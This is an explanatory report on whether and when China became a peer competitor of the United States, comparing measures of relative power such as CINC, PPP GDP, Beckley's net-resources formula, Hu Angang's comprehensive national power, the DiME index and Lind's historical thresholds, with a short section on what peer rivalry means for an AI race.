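# China as a Peer Competitor of the United States: How Relative Power Is Measured, Whether 2010 Is the Right Date, and What Follows for an AI Race

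## What does it mean to call China a peer competitor of the United States?

A peer competitor is a state strong enough to sustain a serious security competition with the leading state. In American writing on foreign policy, the leading state is the United States and the potential peer competitor is nearly always China. According to the usual short history, the United States had no equal after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China became its peer competitor around 2010.

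Few dispute that the United States was the most powerful country after the Cold War. The Pentagon's *2026 National Defense Strategy* says it led "by a wide margin". There is less agreement about whether China is now its peer. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Brian Kot in the interview *Jennifer Lind* that people were looking at the same system and coming to completely different conclusions. Her article *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) reports that some scholars think the United States is still alone at the top, some think China has joined it, and others would also include India, Russia and a few more states.

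Part of this disagreement concerns facts about China, but a good part of it comes from writers using the same words, especially "peer," in different senses.

### Great powers, superpowers and polarity

A great power is a state in the top rank of the international system, and scholars usually judge that rank by how well the state could fight a war. John Mearsheimer, whom Lind quotes, asks whether a state has the forces "to put up a serious fight" in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state in the world, even if it would lose. Wealth alone is not enough. Japan built an economy large enough for the top rank after the Second World War, but its governments kept its armed forces small, and scholars leave it off their lists of great powers for the period. Other writers require more. Nuno Monteiro says a great power must be able to sustain operations, without help, in at least one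 region beyond its own, at a level similar to that of the strongest state. China's forces are strongest close to home, so Mearsheimer's test is much easier for China to pass than Monteiro's, and scholars who agree about China's military strength could still disagree about its rank.

A superpower, as Hans Morgenthau used the word, is a great power that ranks far above the next state. He applied it during the Cold War to the United States and the Soviet Union, which were far ahead of Britain in third place. Some scholars instead define a superpower by what it has, such as control of its home region, global military reach and a large network of allies. China lacks these. Lind goes by rank and counts China as a superpower, because it has some of the strongest capabilities in the world and no third state comes near it.

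Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. A system with one is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. The decades before the Second World War were multipolar, with Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all great powers. The Cold War was bipolar, and the years after it were unipolar. The standard scholarly list for 1950 to 1990 has six great powers, including China, yet nearly everyone calls that period bipolar. Lind's explanation to Kot was that only the United States and the Soviet Union had both wealth and great military strength, since Britain, France and West Germany did not turn their wealth into such strength, and China had the soldiers but a very weak economy.

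Scholars care how many great powers there are because they associate each number with different dangers. When there are many, alliances shift and governments miscalculate. When there is only one, William Wohlforth argues, it is clear who is strongest, so challengers hold back; his critics reply that the lone power will be tempted to use force often against small countries. A system with two great powers is steadier in one respect, since neither depends much on the choices of allies. But Barry Posen calls bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction", in which the superpowers are obsessed with each other's actions and with the economic, military and technological balance between them. Lind adds that the two Cold War superpowers viewed each other's gains as losses.

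One cause of such overreaction is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The other state responds with steps of its own, until both have spent a great deal and neither is safer. This can happen even when neither government wants a war, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for.

In its 2026 strategy, for example, the Pentagon plans a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Chinese coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. It says it has no wish to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, but Chinese planners can't verify that intention the way they can count missiles on the islands. In CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, Bonny Lin and Brian Hart quote a scholar at the China Institute of International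 Studies who welcomed the softer wording but did not believe that Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China. If planners in Beijing share that view, they will order more ships and missiles. The Pentagon already gives China's build-up as a reason for the island defences, and will take the new orders as confirmation that the defences are needed.

### Three readings of "peer"

In ordinary English a peer is an equal, and many people who ask whether China is a peer want to know whether it matches the United States. Someone who reads the word this way will keep looking for the moment when China catches up with the United States or overtakes it.

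Lind thinks parity is the wrong benchmark, and her main example is the Soviet Union. She puts Soviet GDP at its peak at about 44 per cent of American GDP, though a later passage of the same article gives 37 per cent, which is also her figure for the peak in output per person. On either number, the Soviet economy never reached half the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union occupied American diplomacy and military planning for decades. On a more modest reading, then, a peer is a state strong enough to compete seriously, even if it trails far behind. Most scholarly argument uses "peer competitor" in this sense.

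People also call a state a peer because Washington treats it as a rival. In this sense, the label depends on what American officials believe and do, and they can greatly overestimate a country's strength or be slow to recognize it. Lind opens her article with the "missile gap" and "Japan as Number One", two earlier alarms about challengers to American power. Japan never became a military rival. Official alarm is therefore an unreliable measure of a rival's strength, though it is fairly good evidence of how the American government is likely to behave, which is sometimes what one needs to know.

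The three readings can give three different dates, even on a single measure such as military spending. In 2023 China spent 32 per cent as much as the United States, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures that Lind uses. If "peer" means equal, the date has not arrived. If it means strong enough to compete seriously, the date has passed. The middle half of great powers since 1820 spent between 23 and 105 per cent as much as the leading state, and China had entered that range by 2023 at the latest. If it means that Washington treats China as a rival, the natural date is December 2017, when President Trump presented a national security strategy built around competition with China and Russia. Beijing does not report all of its defence spending, so the 32 per cent figure is probably too low, but no plausible correction would make the three dates agree.

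Which reading to prefer depends on the question. Judging whether the United States would win a long war requires knowing about parity. The more modest test is the right one for judging whether China could make such a war, or decades of preparation for one, very costly.

### What Washington has called China, 2006 to 2026

Most of the official vocabulary appears in two series of documents. The White House's national security strategy covers foreign policy as a whole, and the Pentagon's defence strategy translates that strategy into military priorities. Before 2018, the Pentagon's main public strategy document was the Quadrennial Defense Review.

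The Pentagon released one such review on 3 February 2006. AFP's *Pentagon Report Singles Out China As Potential Military Rival* (2006) quoted it that day as saying that, among the major and emerging powers, China had "the greatest potential to compete militarily with the United States". This was a judgement about China's potential. The passage appeared under a heading about countries "at strategic crossroads", and in the extract that China Digital Times published, the Pentagon still hoped China would be a partner against terrorism, piracy and the spread of weapons. The review described India, rather than China, as emerging as "a great power". Later in 2006, in its annual report on Chinese military power, the Department of Defense (2006) judged that China had limited ability to sustain forces at a distance.

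"Near-peer" is another cautious term. Pentagon leaders used it of China for years, according to *It's time to retire the term 'near-peer' competitor*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The term implies that a state may have forces similar to those of the United States but is never its equal. The piece argues for dropping the "near", citing the Pentagon's 2020 finding that China had reached parity or better in several areas of military modernisation. But it concedes that no other country can match the global reach of American forces. It makes a case only for China as a peer in the waters around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which is a narrower claim than its title suggests.

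The United States openly declared the rivalry in its security strategy of December 2017, seven years after 2010, the popular date for China's arrival as a peer. The strategy's slogan, "great power competition", covered both China and Russia. According to Lin and Hart, the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy made long-term competition with both countries its "principal priorities". By 2022 the Biden administration had separated the two. It called China the "most consequential strategic competitor" for the coming decades and the "pacing challenge", meaning the rival whose progress the Pentagon uses to judge its own. The Human Security Centre notes that the administration downgraded Russia to an "acute threat", meaning that it was an immediate danger but no longer the standard for American planning.

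The second Trump administration's security strategy, published on 4 December 2025, dropped the explicit focus on major power competition, as Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution observed. It brought back "near-peer", but with a different meaning. The strategy says that the U.S.-China relationship, once between a rich economy and one of the world's poorest countries, "has transformed into one between near-peers". The EurAsian Times quotes this sentence in *U.S. Admits End of American Era!*, a headline that overstates it, since the sentence is about commerce. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a "near-peer"* points out that the strategy's heading for Asia is about winning "the Economic Future" and preventing military confrontation.

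The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) still claims elsewhere that the United States has the world's largest economy and most capable military. But it also rejects global domination as an American aim, and its list of the country's geographical advantages mentions "other great powers separated by vast oceans". That phrase implies that the government sees the United States as one of several great powers.

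The defence strategy of 23 January 2026 used the mildest language about China in years but ranked its power the highest. It did not label China a strategic competitor or dwell on long-term competition. It called China "the second most powerful country in the world" by any measure, and the most powerful state relative to the United States "since the 19th century". Taken literally, the second claim ranks China above the Soviet Union at its height. Lind's figures support that ranking on nearly every measure except military spending.

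The phrase "by any measure" is harder to defend. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objected that the statement would be "patently false" if nuclear weapons count as a measure of power, and the Pentagon itself credits Russia with the world's largest nuclear arsenal one page later. Lin and Hart connect the mild tone with the visit to China that Trump then expected to make in April 2026. Officials choose such words partly with the next meeting in mind, so the label can change even when China's strength has not.

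### Why the question matters for AI

If a state has a close rival, its leaders may fear that developing a powerful and possibly dangerous technology slowly might let the other side take the lead, and they may accept risks that they would refuse if they had no rival. Posen describes two superpowers fixated on the technological balance, which suggests how strong that fear could become, and the White House already lists American leadership in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing among the country's vital interests. But a peer in general national power is not necessarily a close rival in AI. The Soviet Union led the world in some sciences and built first-rate rockets with less than half of American output, and a country can also be very strong overall but trail in one important technology. The argument about haste therefore applies only if the rival is close in AI itself, or if leaders at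 least believe that it is.

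## How is the relative power of two countries measured?

Political scientists usually measure a country's relative power by dividing its score on some measure by the leading state's score. They do not agree on which measure to use, and the common ones put China's power anywhere from about a quarter to one and a half times that of the United States.

Researchers compare countries' power by counting the resources that help a state get its way, such as people, factories, soldiers and money, because they can't measure power in the everyday sense directly. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. To apply that definition, a researcher would have to know what each government wanted in every dispute and how it would have behaved if left alone. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews,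 2022) points out that no database records this, and none could. Counting resources gives an estimate of what a government has to work with, but some governments use their resources much better than others.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

The best-known index is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from the Correlates of War Project, a group of scholars who collect historical data on states and wars. They assembled the first version in the 1960s, and the current data set, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs from 1816 to 2022. CINC has six indicators:

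- total population
- urban population (people in cities of more than 100,000)
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption, converted into tons of coal
- military personnel
- military expenditure, in US dollars since 1914

For each indicator, the researchers add up the figures for every state in the world and work out each state's share of the total. A state's CINC score is the average of its six shares:

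CINC = (share of population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel + share of energy + share of military personnel + share of military expenditure) ÷ 6

In an example from the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), a state with 300 of the world's 20,000 units of military personnel has a share of 0.015. If its six shares are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, its score is their average, 0.031, or 3.1 per cent of the world's capabilities. A state with a score of 1 would have all the world's people, steel and soldiers. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the documentation for *cow_nmc* in peacesciencer, a software package for conflict researchers.

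Because every indicator has the same weight, one wrong number can greatly distort a country's score. Version 3.0 of the data listed Russia as having 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million, a typing error that raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11.

The project chose indicators that would mean roughly the same thing in 1816 as today, which ruled out many others. It left out geography because the value of a location depends on the opponent. It also left out the quality of political institutions, on the grounds that institutions affect how efficiently a state uses its resources but are not resources themselves.

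CINC gives sensible results for the age of coal and steel but strange ones for recent decades. Lind notes that, on CINC, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind in technology, and China was near parity in the 1980s, when few scholars would have called it America's equal. CINC also ranks India as the third most powerful country in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain. Moyer and colleagues, using version 5.0 of the data, find that China passed the United States in 1995 and had one and a half times its score by 2010. In *The Topography of Geopolitics*, a student essay by the New Zealand army officer Chris Shaw, the Soviet Union passes the United States in the late 1960s and China draws level only in 2004. The project has revised its data several times, which may explain part of the disagreement.

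CINC produces these results because it rewards size and takes no account of skill, organization or technology. A ton of steel counts the same whether or not a country needs it. The journal Russia in Global Affairs, citing the Economist, reports that about half of the 822 million tons China made in 2014 was surplus. The index also counts spending regardless of what it achieves. The political scientist Michael Beckley objects in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that a country could raise its score substantially by making enemies and then building a huge army that burns a lot of oil to fight them.

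### Nominal GDP, PPP GDP and GDP per person

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. It covers software and banking as well as steel, so it suits modern economies better than CINC does. But comparing two countries' GDP requires converting both figures into a single currency, and the conversion method has a very large effect on the result for China.

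Nominal GDP uses market exchange rates, while GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for price differences between countries. If the same haircut costs $5 in one country and $25 in another, it adds five times as much to nominal GDP in the second country but the same amount to PPP GDP in both.

In October 2015 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated China's GDP for that year at $11.4 trillion at market rates and $19.5 trillion at PPP, according to figures reproduced in Russia in Global Affairs. American GDP was $18.0 trillion on both measures, because PPP figures use American prices as the standard. China's economy was therefore 63 per cent of the size of the American economy at market rates and 109 per cent at PPP.

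Each figure suits a different kind of spending. Nominal GDP is the better guide to what a government can buy abroad, such as oil, aircraft engines or computer chips, because it pays world prices for them. Moyer and colleagues use market rates for this reason, arguing that PPP reflects living standards and domestic consumption. But a government pays local wages to soldiers, shipyard workers and engineers at home, and nominal GDP understates how many of them it can hire. China spends a great deal both abroad and at home. PPP figures also depend on estimates of prices across a whole country, which statisticians sometimes revise heavily. In 2014, the IMF significantly raised its PPP figures for China and several other developing countries.

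GDP is a flawed measure of power however it is converted. Economists designed it for the manufacturing economies of the mid-twentieth century, and Lynch and Saunders (2020) argue in *Contemporary Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics* that it misses more of a country's output as production becomes more global and knowledge-based. They think it probably overvalues China and undervalues the United States. It can also fail to reflect how dangerous a state is. North Korea produces less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's output, but it has nuclear weapons and gets far more American attention than that share would suggest.

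GDP's most important flaw in China's case is that a country can have a large GDP because it is populous rather than rich. A large population of poor farmers can produce a large GDP but consume nearly all of it, leaving their government little to spend on weapons or research. Many analysts therefore look at GDP per person as a sign of how advanced an economy is.

But GDP per person is a poor measure of national power. Lind tested whether it could identify the states that historians recognize as great powers, using 969 observations that each compared one country with the leading state in a particular decade. Total GDP separated the great powers from the rest, but GDP per person did not, since many small countries are rich and some great powers were fairly poor. An average also hides differences within a country. China's GDP per person, about $24,500 at PPP, is close to that of Belarus, but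 around 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are far higher. Lind describes China as containing many Belaruses, several poorer Tajikistans and a South Korea. An advanced weapons industry depends on the richest areas, and poverty elsewhere in the country doesn't make its engineers less capable.

### Military spending at exchange rates and at PPP

Military spending seems a more direct measure, since it shows how much of its wealth a government spends on its armed forces, but it also depends on the choice of prices. The ratio of 32 per cent for 2023 uses market exchange rates, although China pays its soldiers Chinese wages in its own currency. According to an estimate that Lind quotes, adjusting for purchasing power would add "well over $100 billion" to the Chinese figure. Lynch and Saunders put the American budget for 2020 at $738 billion, so adding $100 billion would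 raise China's ratio by about 14 percentage points.

Beijing leaves some spending out of its military budget, including spending on the China Coast Guard. The coast guard confronts foreign ships in disputed waters, but it belongs to the People's Armed Police, which has a separate budget.

Even perfectly accurate spending figures would not measure military power, because some governments get much more for their money than others. Saudi Arabia was among the six largest military spenders in 2020, but analysts think it gets poor value for the money. North Korea spent about $4 billion in 2017 and South Korea about $39 billion, yet the North has maintained a stand-off with the South for more than half a century. Some researchers try to correct for this by dividing spending by the number of soldiers. Moyer and colleagues show that this makes the estimates worse, because it gives Saudi Arabia about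 four times the military power of Russia.

The number of soldiers is a poor guide by itself. China had 53 per cent more military personnel than the United States in 2023, but the leading states of the past two centuries generally kept smaller armies than their rivals. Lind thinks the most convincing military comparisons assess which of two countries would prevail in a specific mission. For example, an analyst might work out whether China could land an army on Taiwan while American submarines attacked its ships. The result would not be a ratio, and it would be of little use in predicting a war elsewhere.

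### Net measures: what is left after the bills

CINC, GDP and military budgets are gross measures, which count a country's assets but ignore its liabilities. Beckley proposes subtracting the liabilities to measure net resources. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to eat, and the state has to keep order and care for the elderly. If those costs absorb most of what the population produces, the government has little left to influence other countries.

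Ideally one would draw up a full balance sheet for each country. That takes a great deal of time and data, so Beckley looked for a substitute that scholars could calculate for many countries over many decades. He found it in a remark by the historian Paul Bairoch, who suggested that a formula combining total GDP with GDP per person might capture the strength of a nation. Beckley multiplies the two:

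net resources = GDP × GDP per person

The first term stands for size and the second for efficiency. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of his book, Beckley also uses GDP per person as a proxy for how efficient a country's armed forces are. Dividing China's product by the American one gives the composite ratio:

composite ratio = (China's GDP × China's GDP per person) ÷ (US GDP × US GDP per person)

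Since GDP per person is GDP divided by population, the formula equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries each produce $1 trillion, but one has 20 million people and the other has 100 million, the less populous country scores five times as high.

Beckley's measure corrects several of CINC's mistakes. CINC puts Russia ahead of Germany in 1905, China ahead of Japan in 1930 and the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in 1975, and Beckley's measure reverses all three. When Beckley used each measure to predict who would win wars and lesser military disputes, his own did modestly better. It was right for 78 per cent of wars and 70 per cent of disputes, against 70 and 64 per cent for CINC.

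Moyer and colleagues list cases where Beckley's formula fails, mostly involving small rich states. For 1990, the year Iraq overran Kuwait, it rates Kuwait 30 per cent more powerful than Iraq. It puts Singapore level with Turkey, whose army is nearly ten times as large, and gives North Korea almost no power. Beckley calls the formula a "primitive proxy", and other analysts use it with caution. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), a forecast based on the formula, is an indicator in an Australian index of power in Asia, with a weight of 0.83 per cent.

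The squaring also magnifies any disagreement about the size of China's economy. On the IMF's figures for 2015, China's GDP ratio was 1.7 times as high at PPP as at market rates, so its composite ratio was 2.9 times as high, about 28 per cent at PPP and less than 10 per cent at market rates. The result also depends on the source of the data. Shaw used the Maddison Project, a database of historical GDP, and found that the United States had 4.2 times China's net resources in 2018, which puts China at 24 per cent of the US level. Lind's figure for 2023, from IMF data, is 36 per cent. China's growth accounts for some of that difference, but Shaw notes that the Maddison estimates for China are also lower than some official ones.

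Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed another net measure in *Bread before Guns or Butter* (2020). Their Surplus Domestic Product starts from the idea that people must eat before a government can spend anything on weapons or welfare. It deducts the cost of bare subsistence for the whole population from GDP:

Surplus Domestic Product = GDP − (cost of subsistence per person × population)

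This deduction removes most of GDP in a country where most people live close to subsistence, but very little in China today. If subsistence cost a generous $2,000 per person a year, the deduction would remove about 8 per cent of Chinese output and 2 per cent of American output. China's PPP GDP would fall from 130 per cent of America's to about 122 per cent, whereas Beckley's formula lowers the ratio to 36 per cent. Surplus Domestic Product probably overstates China's power because it treats everything above subsistence as available to the state, although the government also has to pay for pensions, hospitals and police. For a given GDP, Beckley's formula gives a more populous country a lower score, however far above subsistence its people live.

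### Comprehensive national power

Chinese scholars have their own tradition of adding up a state's strengths, under the name "comprehensive national power". One well-known version is by the economist Hu Angang, who published it in 2015. He uses 17 indicators in eight groups and, like the makers of CINC, turns everything into shares of the world total. Economic resources and science and technology each have a weight of 0.2, and the other six groups have 0.1 each. Russia in Global Affairs gives his figures for 2013:

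| Group | Weight | What it counts | China's share (%) | US share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.2 | GDP at PPP | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| Science and technology | 0.2 | Research spending, internet users, patent applications, scientific papers (equal weights) | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| Human capital | 0.1 | Working-age population × average years of schooling | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| Natural resources | 0.1 | Cropland, fresh water, commercial energy (equal weights) | 12.1 | 11.5 |
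| Capital | 0.1 | Domestic investment (0.4), stock market value (0.3), net foreign direct investment (0.3) | 19.1 | 22.0 |
| Government | 0.1 | Central government spending | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Military | 0.1 | Military spending (0.6), size of armed forces (0.4) | 12.6 | 18.2 |
| International | 0.1 | Exports and imports (equal weights) | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **16.6** | **16.3** |

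On these figures, China overtook the United States in 2013, and Hu estimates that its lead widened in 2014, to 17.1 per cent against 15.3. But the United States is ahead in six of the eight groups. China's lead comes almost entirely from human capital, which Hu calculates by multiplying the number of people of working age by their average years of schooling. Two people who left school after six years therefore count as much as one who stayed for twelve. Without this group, China's total would be about 90 per cent of the American total.

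Other choices help China too. Hu uses PPP for GDP, which favours China, and he counts internet users as a technological resource, although their number largely reflects the size of the population. In the capital group, he counts investment even when it goes into factories that nobody needs, and share prices even though they can collapse within months, as China's did soon after he published. Russia in Global Affairs concludes that one can't say for certain that China had surpassed the United States, but it takes Hu's claim of parity seriously as a political statement. Hu believed this parity was the material basis for Xi Jinping's 2013 proposal of a new type of relationship between the two countries.

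### The index of Moyer, Meisel and Matthews

Moyer and colleagues wanted an index that kept Beckley's idea of net resources and could also deal with countries like North Korea. Their DiME Index, short for diplomacy, military and economy, averages a country's share of the world total on five indicators:

DiME = 0.2 × (share of diplomatic representation + share of military spending + share of nuclear weapons + share of GDP × GDP per person + share of trade)

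Diplomacy thus makes up 20 per cent of the index, and military and economic strength 40 per cent each. The index uses Beckley's product at market exchange rates, whereas Beckley uses PPP. Because the product squares GDP, this greatly lowers China's score. By this measure, China had 8.5 per cent of the world's capabilities in 2021 and the United States had 18.2 per cent, so China's share was 47 per cent of the American one.

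The nuclear part uses the natural logarithm of the number of warheads plus one, so each extra warhead counts for less than the one before. In the 2010s the United States had on average 4,985 warheads and China 243. China had about 5 per cent as many, but the logarithm gives it about 65 per cent of the American score. This makes some sense, since a state's first hundred warheads change how others treat it far more than its fifth thousand. The logarithm also gives small nuclear states a lot of credit. The DiME ranking for 2020 has Pakistan ninth and Israel tenth, with Canada and Italy outside the top ten. Moyer and colleagues also acknowledge that their indicators overlap, because trade and military spending are parts of GDP. A rich trading country therefore gets credit for some of the same wealth more than once.

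### One pair of countries, many ratios

For 2023, Lind gives China a PPP GDP ratio of 130 per cent and a composite ratio of 36 per cent. Dividing the second by the first shows what she must have used for GDP per person:

36 ÷ 130 = 0.28, or 28 per cent of the American level

So China's GDP was about a third larger than that of the United States, its GDP per person was a little more than a quarter as large, and multiplying the two ratios gives slightly more than a third. These figures imply that China has 4.7 times as many people as the United States, but it has a little over four times as many. With the correct population, a GDP ratio of 130 per cent would give a composite ratio of about 40 per cent. The population error is small compared with the differences between measures.

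| Measure | Year | China as % of the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, PPP | 2023 | 28 | Calculated from Lind |
| Military spending, market rates | 2023 | 32 | Lind |
| GDP × GDP per person, PPP | 2023 | 36 | Lind |
| DiME Index | 2021 | 47 | Moyer and colleagues |
| Nominal GDP | 2019 | 67–69 | Lynch and Saunders |
| Comprehensive national power | 2014 | 112 | Hu, in Russia in Global Affairs |
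| GDP, PPP | 2023 | 130 | Lind |
| CINC | 2010 | about 150 | Moyer and colleagues |
| Military personnel | 2023 | 153 | Lind |

The figures are for different years, partly because the CINC data stop in 2022, but a few years of growth could not explain the gap between 36 and 130. Much of the gap comes from how each measure treats China's population. CINC counts both total and urban population as assets, so city residents count twice, and Hu's index counts population in China's favor under human capital, while Beckley's formula divides by it. Most of the remaining difference comes from prices, since every figure that includes Chinese output or spending is higher at PPP than at market exchange rates.

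A writer can easily find one respectable measure on which China looks overwhelming and another on which it looks weak. Even a single ratio is hard to interpret without a comparison. A composite ratio of 36 per cent seems to put China far behind, and Beckley interprets low scores on this measure that way. Lind compares the ratio with the scores of earlier great powers, as she does for military spending, and most of them scored lower than China does now.

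## Did China become a peer competitor around 2010?

The popular date of 2010 is about right for China's economy and about three years too early for its military spending, if the standard is the level past great powers reached. The date has no standard source. Scholars who think China has joined the United States at the top mostly began to say so in 2018 or later. In 2010, a leading American assessment still predicted that the United States would stay on top alone, and Chinese scholars who were proud of their country's rise ranked China second.

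### The search for a source

The closest source for the 2010 date is a study of technology by Harvard's Belfer Center (2021). The Center describes how little attention American forecasters paid to China at the turn of the century. *Time* magazine declared in a special issue that China could not become an industrial giant in the twenty-first century because its population was too large and its output too small. China's income per person was then about the same as Guyana's. "By 2010, this picture was beginning to change," the Center writes. This passage dates the start of a change in industry and technology to 2010.

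In 2021 the Belfer Center was still urging officials to call China a "full-spectrum peer" instead of a "near peer competitor", the phrase the Director of National Intelligence had used that March. Writing on AI doesn't support the 2010 date any better. A Belfer Center paper calls China a full-spectrum peer competitor in AI "today", and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017.

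Former officials and scholars of international relations also tend to choose later dates. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on foreign policy under President Obama, wrote in 2018 that China was "on the path to becoming a military peer" (quoted in World Politics Review's *How to Know When China Is Pulling Even With the United States*). Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, wrote in *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One* (2015) that the international system appeared to be moving toward bipolarity. Lind cites a 2020 article of his whose title dates the start of the bipolar world to 2019. She also cites Øystein Tunsjø's 2018 book *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* and Cliff Kupchan's 2021 article "Bipolarity Is Back".

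People probably remember 2010 because of two economic milestones, but neither shows that China had become a peer of the United States. China's nominal GDP passed Japan's that year, $6.1 trillion against $5.8 trillion, which made its economy the second largest in the world. By most counts China also overtook the United States as the largest manufacturer at about the same time. But its nominal GDP was still only 41 per cent of the American figure, and Japan had held second place for decades without becoming a military rival of the United States.

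### What Americans and Chinese thought at the time

*Understanding America's Contested Primacy* (Edelman, 2010) is one of the fullest American assessments from that year. Eric Edelman, who had been the Pentagon's head of policy until January 2009, wrote it for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an independent think tank in Washington. He concluded that American predominance could well continue "in a unipolar system", though the lead would be less clear than in the 1990s. He expected economic limits at home to constrain the United States and regional powers to contest its position more often, with China the biggest challenge in Asia.

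Edelman used the term "peer competitor" for the Soviet Union and did not think any country had replaced it. He expected trouble in particular regions, but no rival ready to challenge the United States in every area. He also listed reasons why China's rise might falter, including waste in state-backed industries, growing protest and a population that would soon begin to age and shrink. He noted that some observers thought China was close to collapse.

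Edelman was arguing against what he called "declinism", and he feared that American leaders would bring about decline if they believed in it. His main target was *Global Trends 2025*, a forecast released in November 2008 by the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American government. Four years earlier, the council had expected the United States to remain far ahead until at least 2020. Now it predicted a multipolar world by 2025, though it thought the United States would probably remain the most powerful single state. It also expected China to have the world's second-largest economy by 2025 if trends continued. American analysts on both sides of the argument therefore saw China as a rising power among several, and even the more pessimistic side underestimated how fast its economy would grow, since China reached second place in 2010.

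Erik Quam, who heads a group studying China at the American military's Indo-Pacific Command, writes in *CNP Part III* that many Chinese scholars decided in these years that China had become the second most powerful country in the world, judged by comprehensive national power, but disagreed about when. Hu Angang, the economist whose index puts China ahead of the United States in 2013, wrote that China reached second place in 2008. Yet the 2010 and 2011 volumes of an annual he edited had China in second place from 2005. Men Honghua, another scholar, placed the change in the second decade of the century.

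A country can rank second and still be far behind the leader. Quam found no other analyst who accepted Hu's further claim that China had overtaken the United States by 2013. The ranking still mattered for policy, because Chinese theorists of national power hold that a state's foreign policy should depend on how strong it is relative to others. For two decades, Chinese governments had followed a maxim known in English as "hide and bide", which meant keeping a low profile while building up strength. The political scientist Rush Doshi, whom Quam cites, finds that Chinese leaders moved away from it in 2009 and 2010.

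China's conduct changed around 2010. That year its foreign minister told a meeting of Southeast Asian states that China was a big country and the others were small countries, "and that is just a fact". Also in 2010, Quam writes, China cut off exports of rare earth metals to Japan, which was buying about 80 per cent of its supply from China. In 2012 China blocked imports of Philippine fruit during a dispute over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and in 2013 it began to build artificial islands further south. Xi Jinping took power only in late 2012, so he cannot have started the shift.

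This evidence about Chinese confidence and behaviour is the best case for 2010 as a turning point. Quam shows that optimistic rankings came before assertive policies, but most of his evidence about motives comes from scholars, think tanks and official media. He presents the rankings as one likely cause among several. The 2008 financial crisis, which hit the United States much harder than China, could have produced both the rankings and the new policies.

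### Lind's thresholds

Judging whether China was strong enough to be a peer competitor in 2010 requires a standard, because what people believed at the time can't settle the question. Debates about rising powers usually lack one. Writers say that China is "catching up" or "lags far behind" without saying how much power would be enough. Lind's article takes its standard from history, in four steps.

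Lind starts with a widely used list of great powers that the scholars Melvin Small and J. David Singer compiled in the 1970s and 1980s, and she treats it as correct for 1820 to 1990. It has five members in the early nineteenth century, six from 1860 to 1890 and up to eight between 1900 and 1940. Each period also has a leading state, Britain until 1890 and the United States from 1900.

Next she compares each great power with the leading state once a decade. For example, she divides France's GDP in 1880 by Britain's. Each comparison is a "dyad-decade", a pair of countries in a given decade. She has 76 for economic measures and 92 for military ones, drawn from Angus Maddison's estimates of historical GDP and the Correlates of War data on armed forces.

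The third step checks whether a measure distinguishes great powers from other states. GDP per person fails, as the previous section explained, so Lind drops it. GDP, the composite ratio (GDP times GDP per person) and the two military measures pass. Military spending separates the groups especially well, because middle powers typically spent 2 to 13 per cent as much as the leading state, far less than great powers did.

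Finally, she ranks the great powers' ratios and takes the middle half as the "normal range". The bottom of that range is her threshold for a great power.

| Measure, as % of the leading state | Normal range | Median | China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

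The low numbers in the second and third columns are her most important result. A typical great power had about a quarter of the leading state's GDP, about half its military budget, and less than a sixth on the composite ratio. China's 36 per cent on the composite ratio is well above the normal range, and its military spending is in the lower part of the range for military budgets.

Lind concludes that China is already strong enough to be a peer competitor, but she assesses its strength only for 2023. She says China rose "over the past two decades" and doesn't work out when it passed each threshold.

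### When China crossed each threshold

The ratios in the next table are this report's own calculations. The military ratios use spending estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), at market exchange rates. The GDP ratios for the 1990s use IMF data at purchasing power parity. Later GDP ratios are estimates, made by adjusting the IMF's 1999 ratio of about 31 per cent for each country's subsequent growth in real output.

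The composite ratio follows from GDP and population. In 2010 China's GDP was about 75 per cent of America's and it had 4.3 times as many people, so its GDP per person was about 17 per cent of the American level:

0.75 × 0.17 = 0.13, or 13 per cent

| China as % of the United States | GDP, PPP | GDP × GDP per person, PPP | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 17 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2000 | 33 | 2 | 7 |
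| 2005 | 46 | 5 | 9 |
| 2010 | 75 | 13 | 16 |
| 2015 | 98 | 22 | 34 |
| 2020 | 120 | 34 | 33 |
| 2025 | 132 | 43 | 35 |
| *Lind's threshold* | *17* | *8* | *23* |
| **Year China crossed it** | **1991** | **2008** | **2013** |
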